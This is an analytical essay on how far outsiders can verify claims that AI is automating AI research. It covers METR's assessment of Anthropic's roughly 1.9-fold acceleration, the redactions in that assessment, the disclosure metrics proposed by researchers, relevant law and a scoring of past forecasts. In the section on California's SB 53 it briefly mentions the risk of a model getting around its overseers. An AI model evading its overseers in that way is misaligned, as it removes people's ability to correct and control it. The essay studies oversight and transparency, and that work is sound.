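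If the records can be trusted, an announcement like this shows that the company has a system matching its own description, but it can't show that the description matches what people understood the goal to mean when the company set it. That matters for the forecasts because an "intern" that needs directing is much weaker evidence for a "true automated AI researcher" in March 2028 than one that plans its own next experiment.

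The labs' detailed results are more trustworthy than their headline claims, because results that limit a company's main claim are less likely to come from generous grading. OpenAI reported that people had to step in on most of the longer successful tasks, that agents did almost no high-level planning, and that agents failed at three-quarters of one kind of coding task. Anthropic reported no full autonomy. If either company's model graded too generously, the agents' true performance was even lower than reported.

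Outside tests on real work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models attempt tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by an Epoch AI researcher.

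A report that misses a third of the requirements may be unusable, so a score of 65% on a marking scheme doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI wrote and graded these tasks itself, so it had some of the same freedom as the labs, but it did not build the models and it already held its staff to the standard. The tasks also come from a research institute that has no large training runs to manage, so they support the labs' figures only in a general way.

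Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its safety practices and measures like its automation index. It expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down, so the evaluators have reason to record how Anthropic calculates each one. Otherwise nobody could tell a real slowdown from a change in method.

OpenAI could remove much of the doubt about its next milestone, the automated researcher, by defining it now, including the length of the projects, the success rate and the amount of human help allowed. It could also ask an outside group to choose the projects and judge the results. OpenAI has argued that companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. If it again publishes the definition only when it announces that it has reached the milestone, outsiders will have to work out for themselves whether the goal has changed.

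## What METR found with access to Anthropic

In 2026, METR published three assessments of Anthropic's evidence on automated research. Two reviewed the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the third, METR spent eleven weeks studying internal records. Over those months, the main question shifted from whether a model could replace researchers to how much faster AI was making them.

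### The February and August risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

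METR's main objection was to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse. Its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's polls at the time had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer was more than 5% of the total. Even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence, because if all 16 people in a survey say that a model can't replace a colleague, as many as 17% of a larger staff could plausibly think that it can.

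METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that speedup could be dangerous too.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. The tests are stronger evidence, because a company that had automated a field might not announce it. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and expected Anthropic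 to revise the public report.

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, in the version in force since July, uses it to define a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

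*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version Anthropic showed METR. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

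METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and the public sentence presented a close call as a clear negative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. Cotra reports that by November, Anthropic had written in its stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

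### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published that review on 5 November, along with its main assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staff numbers and AI use.

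Anthropic also gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, and test scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff and its forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented. But, as Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it relied largely on the company's own measurements.

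METR mainly asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic had invited METR to do the work while preparing for its stock market listing, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

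Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or three times. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully autonomously, to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

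### From many tests to one rate

The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because AECI adds internal tests to the public ones.

An index of this kind treats a model's ability as a single number and fits an S-shaped curve to each test, much like the curve behind METR's time horizons:

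expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The software chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

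The scale becomes unreliable when models score near 100%. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 should score 88%, one at 160 should score 98.2% and one at 170 should score 99.8%. The top two models differ by ten points of ability but by less than two percentage points on the test, so a few wrong answers in the marking key could hide the difference. METR warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly saturated in this way.

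Progress is measured by plotting each model's index score against its date and fitting a line through the best models. The slope is the number of points gained per year. If the slope changes at some date, the acceleration is the ratio of the new slope to the old one.

The result depends heavily on where the new line starts, as Anthropic showed when it published the index in April. If the line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, released in February, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Opus 4.6 scored about 153, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. The line that starts in February reflects little more than that jump, so the higher figure is not a good estimate of a lasting pace.

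By November METR had more models to work with, including unreleased ones. It estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR in November, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
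| METR, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 comes from the earlier period used for comparison. If the recent slope is about 29 points a year in both cases, an acceleration of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15, and 1.4 implies about 21. So the best models from all companies were improving faster in 2024 and 2025 than Anthropic's own.

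METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' early scores were inflated and the 1.9 figure is the better guide. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anthropic's policy bases its threshold on the fastest sustained earlier rate, so if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the company could be further from the threshold than 1.9 suggests.

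### One large model

Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models, so its high score might have been a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. The evidence in April fitted this explanation fairly well. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Anthropic placed Opus 4.7, which it released soon afterwards, only about one point above it.

METR answered with the scores of the unreleased models, which stayed on the steeper line. If Mythos Preview had been only a jump, later models should have improved along a line parallel to the old one. Mowshowitz, who thinks the jump was a defensible reading of the public models alone, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times once METR added the internal ones.

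A jump could still explain part of the gain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart to allow for both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. This fits the points quite well, with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. The ratio rises to 1.69 if the change of slope is delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give staff time to start using the model. On this reading, Anthropic still sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

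METR's time horizons also suggest a smaller figure. As dprkay notes, a steady gain on the index corresponds to time horizons that double at a steady rate, so doubling the index's slope should halve the doubling time. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which means horizons are doubling 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. This comparison is rough because the horizons are measured on software tasks and public models.

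### Late reasoning training and tuned benchmarks

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024 and still running after METR's assessment. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If each company sped up once, nostalgebraist argues, Anthropic's acceleration might be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than OpenAI's. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's earlier jump, because agents were not good enough then.

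METR partly agrees. It thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its claim that AI explains most of the speedup is about the current pace. Both views could be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it as the first gain faded. That would require one cause to replace the other without clearly changing the slope, which is possible, though a single cause would be a simpler explanation. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, which would fit a growing contribution from AI better than a straight line does.

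Nostalgebraist's argument also plausibly explains the drop to 1.4 when METR included all developers. Progress in the leading models had already sped up in 2024, so the earlier period looked faster and the later speedup looked smaller. The argument is probably the most serious public challenge to METR's explanation, though Nostalgebraist doesn't dispute that Anthropic's models improved faster.

Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. A lab can train its models on problems that resemble the tests, which raises scores faster than general ability. Tuning would explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had increased it around October 2025, and METR thought Anthropic might tune less than its rivals. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and said the link to wider ability was uncertain. The index may also hide changes in pace. Researchers build harder tests when models master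 the old ones, and labs train for whatever tests are current, which dprkay thinks might bias scores toward a straight-line trend.

Anthropic showed METR training measurements that might help separate tuning from real gains, because some of them don't depend on the scores of finished models. METR could not publish the most important measurements.

### More computing

Anthropic's training runs grew throughout the period. Steady growth in training compute would have kept the index rising at its old rate, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster. METR compared the index with Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. This is METR's firmest answer to an alternative explanation, but readers can't repeat the comparison without the records.

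As dprkay points out, the statement may cover only the change of slope. Mythos Preview could still have used far more computing than the Opus models around it, which would bring back part of the jump. METR's published statement also concerns training, but labs need chips for experiments too, and more computing for experiments could help researchers find better methods faster. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

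Hiring is another possible factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. METR saw staff numbers, so it could account for growth in the workforce, though the quality of new staff is harder to measure.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute, heard from Anthropic staff about what had changed, and seen the company's analyses of how AI sped up their work, but it did not use a formula to derive the 80% from this evidence. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for the share. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain.

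To see what 80% means, suppose that a lab's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30. Of the extra 15 points, AI accounts for 12 and other causes for three. There are three reasonable ways to express AI's effect as a speedup:

- With AI's contribution alone, the lab would gain 27 points a year, 1.8 times the old pace.
- Without AI, it would gain 18 points a year, so AI now makes progress 30/18, or about 1.67, times as fast.
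- If the causes multiply each other, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the rest is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Together they make two.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's part at 1.7, in the middle of this range. They work at the AI Futures Project, and the estimate was their main reason for forecasting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The choice of method makes little difference to AI's part. The starting figures matter much more, as the multiplying version shows:

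| Overall pace, compared with before | AI's part, if it caused half the acceleration | AI's part, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 times | 1.23 times |
| 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

All these figures fit METR's published uncertainty, since "a majority" could mean little more than half. Someone who accepts the whole assessment could therefore believe that AI speeds up progress by 14% or that it more than doubles the pace. The middle of the range is more likely than the ends, but a forecast based on 1.7 alone is much too precise.

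By Redwood Research's formula, AI could make progress 1.74 times as fast only if staff worked about 3.9 times as fast. The median answer in Anthropic's March poll was close to 3.9, but Redwood had thought it very unlikely that staff were really working that much faster. The models had improved by the autumn, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The table also shows why people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. AI alone doubles the pace only if both the overall acceleration and AI's share are near the top of their ranges. But the policy, as Cotra describes it, requires a doubling that is *plausibly* due to AI, not proof that AI caused all of it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That view is reasonable if the overall acceleration is about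 2, but wrong if it is 1.4, the estimate for all developers.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, considers what this implies for a self-reinforcing loop in which better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first link. On the second, it counts against the view that a chip shortage would cancel most of the benefit of faster staff, because Anthropic's progress sped up while its computing power grew at its usual rate. Chips could still become the limit later.

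For the third link, Davidson thinks part of the recent gain came from progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If AI contributed less to the speedup, easier progress must explain more of it. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". This distinction is sensible because METR measured a faster pace over about a year and could not observe several generations of models each arriving sooner than the last.

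### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. It used that right to write that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that most informed them. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors go faster.

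METR saw information it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR gives one researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

Readers can check the slope of the published index, as dprkay's redrawn charts show. But they must trust METR that the redacted evidence points to about two rather than 1.3, and they must trust its estimate of AI's share and its finding that no bottleneck is in sight. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain.

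METR's judgment deserves some weight. In May it had criticized Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with the company's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm a view it already held. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. However, METR admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

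Anthropic's stated reason is plausible for some of the evidence. If rivals saw an estimate of how much each new training method helped, they would know which methods to copy. The reason is less convincing for an overall rate of improvement, which would show them little about how a company achieved it.

OpenAI published data of this kind in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines its figures on how well 13 of its models, before any further training, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The figures are in log-perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Both larger models and better methods can lower it, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's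 research became seven times as fast. But OpenAI evidently decided that it could publish these figures without revealing how it trains its models.

Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the study but wants fewer redactions, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic could also show the unredacted assessment to a second group of evaluators under the same confidentiality rules. If they independently reached a similar estimate, the public would depend less on METR's judgment, and Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing new.

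## What could be checked without inside access

Most people who want to judge the insiders' forecasts will never see the records that Anthropic showed METR, but they can still check some kinds of evidence. In the table, "repeating a measurement" means producing the number again from scratch, which is much harder than recalculating it from someone else's data.

| Evidence | Is the data public? | Is the method public? | Can an outsider repeat it? | Has anyone done so? |
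|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes, for the Riemann proof |
| Test scores of released models | Scores and many of the questions | Mostly | Yes | Yes, Epoch AI and others run their own tests |
| METR's time horizons | Results of the runs, but only about 15% of the tasks | Yes | The curves, but not most of the tests | Several groups have recomputed the curves |
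| METR's trials with developers | Enough for a reanalysis | Yes | Yes, but few people will now work without AI | METR tried, and doesn't trust the result |
| Surveys of lab staff | Summaries only | Partly | Only with other workers | METR surveyed 349 technical workers |
| AI's share of a lab's code | No | Partly | No | Redwood Research made a rough estimate without the records |
| Success rates of a lab's own agents | No | Partly | No | Naam compared them with public benchmarks |
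| METR's study of Anthropic | The index chart and little else | Partly | Only the slope of the index | dprkay redrew the chart |

The upper rows mostly concern what a model can do with a task somebody has written down. The lower rows concern how a lab's own work is changing, which is much more relevant to automated AI research. Outsiders can check almost none of the evidence in the lower rows.

### Released models and private records

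Outsiders test released models, while insiders cite newer models and private logs. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months ahead of the public ones has a horizon about 1.8 times as long, and one six months ahead about 3.2 times as long. A chart of released models can therefore be accurate but out of date. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when METR included unreleased models.

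The delay between a model's internal use and its public release could grow just when it matters most. Toner and colleagues point out that a company whose models speed up its research has a reason to keep the best one to itself for longer. In the scenario that worries them most, research accelerates enormously inside a company and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start operating in the world. They list this delay among the easiest indicators to collect. A company would only have to publish the dates when its staff started using each model and when customers could.

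Even if labs released every model on the day they finished it, outsiders would still know less than the labs, because the logs would be private. Testing a released model can't show how often researchers correct it or which jobs they have stopped doing themselves. Chan and colleagues add that tests quickly stop being useful, including the ones METR uses to measure time horizons, which it designed to last.

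Private evidence can also mislead the people who have it. Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but when the company investigated, it found the contributions were smaller than staff had believed. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to investigate and publish its findings.

### Patchy and voluntary

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, came out of a closed-door workshop in July 2025. Leading AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed for a day and a half how automated research might develop and how people could tell if it was happening. Toner and colleagues concluded that public knowledge depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

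They gave three reasons. Many useful figures take effort to collect, and companies have little incentive to collect them. Some figures would help competitors. Companies may also share the figures that support a story they want investors to believe.

The third reason suggests that published figures will tend to exaggerate. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. Both seem to happen. Amodei's remarks overstated AI's share of Anthropic's code compared with a strict count, while the company's public account of its speedup played down its private estimate. So outsiders can't correct for bias by lowering every figure.

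The labs have published far more since January, including OpenAI's success rates, Anthropic's automation index and the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic allowed to be published. Calling their disclosure "patchy" is now a little harsh, but it is still voluntary. Each company also chooses its own measures, so outsiders can't compare their figures.

Toner and colleagues arrange AI research as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January they knew of benchmarks for the lower two and none for the upper two. METR's task of designing an evaluation and Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended projects have since begun to test the third rung, on a handful of examples. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on the top rung until shortly before full automation, which requires all four. In the meantime, they suggest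 tracking how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. That is a sensible stopgap, but it gives at most two or three data points, and the last step may not take as long as the earlier ones.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. The table lists six of them with the closest figures the labs have published since.

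| Proposed metric | What it could show | Closest published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on AI's help | Which kinds of work people feel AI speeds up | Anthropic's poll of 130 people |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to checking it | Anthropic's study of its employees, on meetings and the hours agents run |
| How a lab divides its computing power | Whether chips are shifting towards the lab's own agents | Anthropic's September measures; OpenAI's figures for a few weeks in August |
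| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Whether methods are improving faster | OpenAI's log-perplexity data, which mix better methods with larger models |
| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Whether checking keeps up with output | Anthropic's comparison of how often staff deleted or reversed agents' code and people's code |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has entered the decide phase | OpenAI's finding that little of its agents' output was high-level planning |

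The last of these is probably the most useful for judging insiders' forecasts, because there is so little evidence about AI's role in decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short survey to approvals that companies already require, such as the sign-off for a large training run. The survey would ask whether AI had drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Staff might understate AI's influence to protect their reputations, but the survey would still show a trend if that bias stayed about the same.

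A log of how researchers spend their time would narrow Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's uplift. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. Employees may well object to it, and it would miss the thinking they do away from a computer.

Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity, and the division of computing power and AI's role in major decisions as high. Labs have mostly published the less sensitive figures, so the public tends to get the less informative ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

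Outsiders could estimate two of the 14 measures. They could roughly count a lab's researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, and roughly guess how it uses its chips from published spending figures. The headcount is hard to interpret, though. Companies might fire researchers because AI can do the work, but until the last human tasks are automated, each researcher becomes more valuable, so companies may hire more of them. A lab's research staff could therefore be growing even when automation is nearly complete.

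The other metrics have a similar weakness near full automation. Suppose AI does its part in almost no time and its share of the work rises from 95% to 97.5%. By Amdahl's law, research would double in speed, from 20 times the original to 40 times, but a chart of AI's share would hardly change.

Anyone relying on these metrics would also have to trust the company that collected them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect some of the data under a common procedure. This would be fairly cheap for staff surveys, and it would have prevented most of METR's complaints in May about Anthropic's small, poorly framed survey.

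### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to requiring disclosure on this point. Each large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the "internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan and colleagues), including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But a company could comply in full without publishing any figures on how much of its research AI does or how much faster that research has become.

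The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, but Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal the indicators they cared about. They also noted that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and only outside the EU. Most automated research at American labs could use such models.

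The companies' safety frameworks address automated research more directly. Chan and colleagues describe a "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Each company decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, using figures that outsiders can't see.

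Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier alternative, in which companies would give detailed reports to government and more general ones to the public. Workshop participants who had worked in government objected that companies already tell agencies a good deal informally, and that a strict legal duty might leave company lawyers to decide what to share. They also said a law might specify measures that go out of date.

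Experience already supports the second objection. A law written in early 2025 would probably have required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, and by late 2026 that figure was nearly useless at Anthropic because it was so close to 100%. A better rule would require companies to publish how they calculate whatever they report, and to keep publishing the old series for a while after any change. At least one company, OpenAI, already supports mandatory tracking.

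Whistleblower protection is relevant when a company's reports leave out something its staff know. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but automating research very quickly isn't illegal. SB 53 includes protections meant for employees of AI developers, which should help somewhat.

### Scoring the forecasts

Outsiders can check a forecast that gives a number and a date by comparing the number with what had happened by that date. If insiders' private evidence is informative, their forecasts should have been more accurate than other people's.

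Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

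| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
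| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking because it shows that even experts who had published at leading AI conferences got the forecast wrong. Todd was also badly wrong, giving the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

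This record supports taking insiders' forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that inside information made them accurate. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress will forecast well in a period of fast progress. The *AI 2027* scenario, which people outside the labs wrote, was also among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving about 70–90% as fast as it predicted. It even underestimated revenue, projecting a rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

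Other outsiders did well too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the actual result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the forecast was 20 points too low. People who thought carefully about particular tests one year ahead mostly did well. Todd's misses tend to come from longer forecasts, where a small error in the growth rate has more time to compound.

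Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb surprisingly fast.

Because of the first reason, the misses are less independent than they look. Most of them could be explained by one wrong guess, that progress would fall back towards its old pace. If progress did slow in 2027, forecasters who had learned to expect fast progress would all be wrong at once.

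Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and it has had little. Forecasters did underestimate test scores and revenue. I expect automated AI research to lag test scores too, because it involves scarce chips, vague requests and slow feedback. But I expect it to lag by less than the economy has, because it is done on computers by people who know the models extremely well.

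Todd's rule, which stretches a forecast's timeline by a factor of one to three, can be applied to the insiders' main dates. It fits Amodei's code forecast well, since the outer limit was six months and the forecast came true at Anthropic after about 18. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself, which becomes a range from early 2027 to early 2032. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, set in October 2025, becomes a range from March 2028 to early 2033. The adjustment is crude because Todd derived the rule from short forecasts, but both ranges are wide enough to include the views of people who think they disagree strongly with the labs.

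### From public data to inside data

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026, and each update relied more on evidence that outsiders can't check. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because METR's published time horizons had recently been doubling faster than the group had assumed. Readers could download the same data and redo the calculation.

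In August the group added a method that starts from uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift in coding, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

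Anyone can use the formula, but the starting figure is hard to determine. The best public measurement is METR's second trial with developers, and starting from its low end, 1.04, the formula gives the spring of 2030. The best-known inside measurement is Anthropic's staff poll, and starting from its average answer, four, the formula gives the autumn of 2027. Lifland and colleagues treat 1.04 as close to a lower bound and suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate.

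The forecasts depended about as much on judgment as on data. In August, the three forecasters shared models and evidence, but their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a more demanding milestone to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. In their group's new update, they call it a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change in their forecast, and used several methods to estimate a date from it.

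| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

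Most of the methods depend on figures from inside Anthropic, either directly or through METR, so the agreement among these dates is less reassuring than it looks. If the company's figures are too high, several of the dates will be too early.

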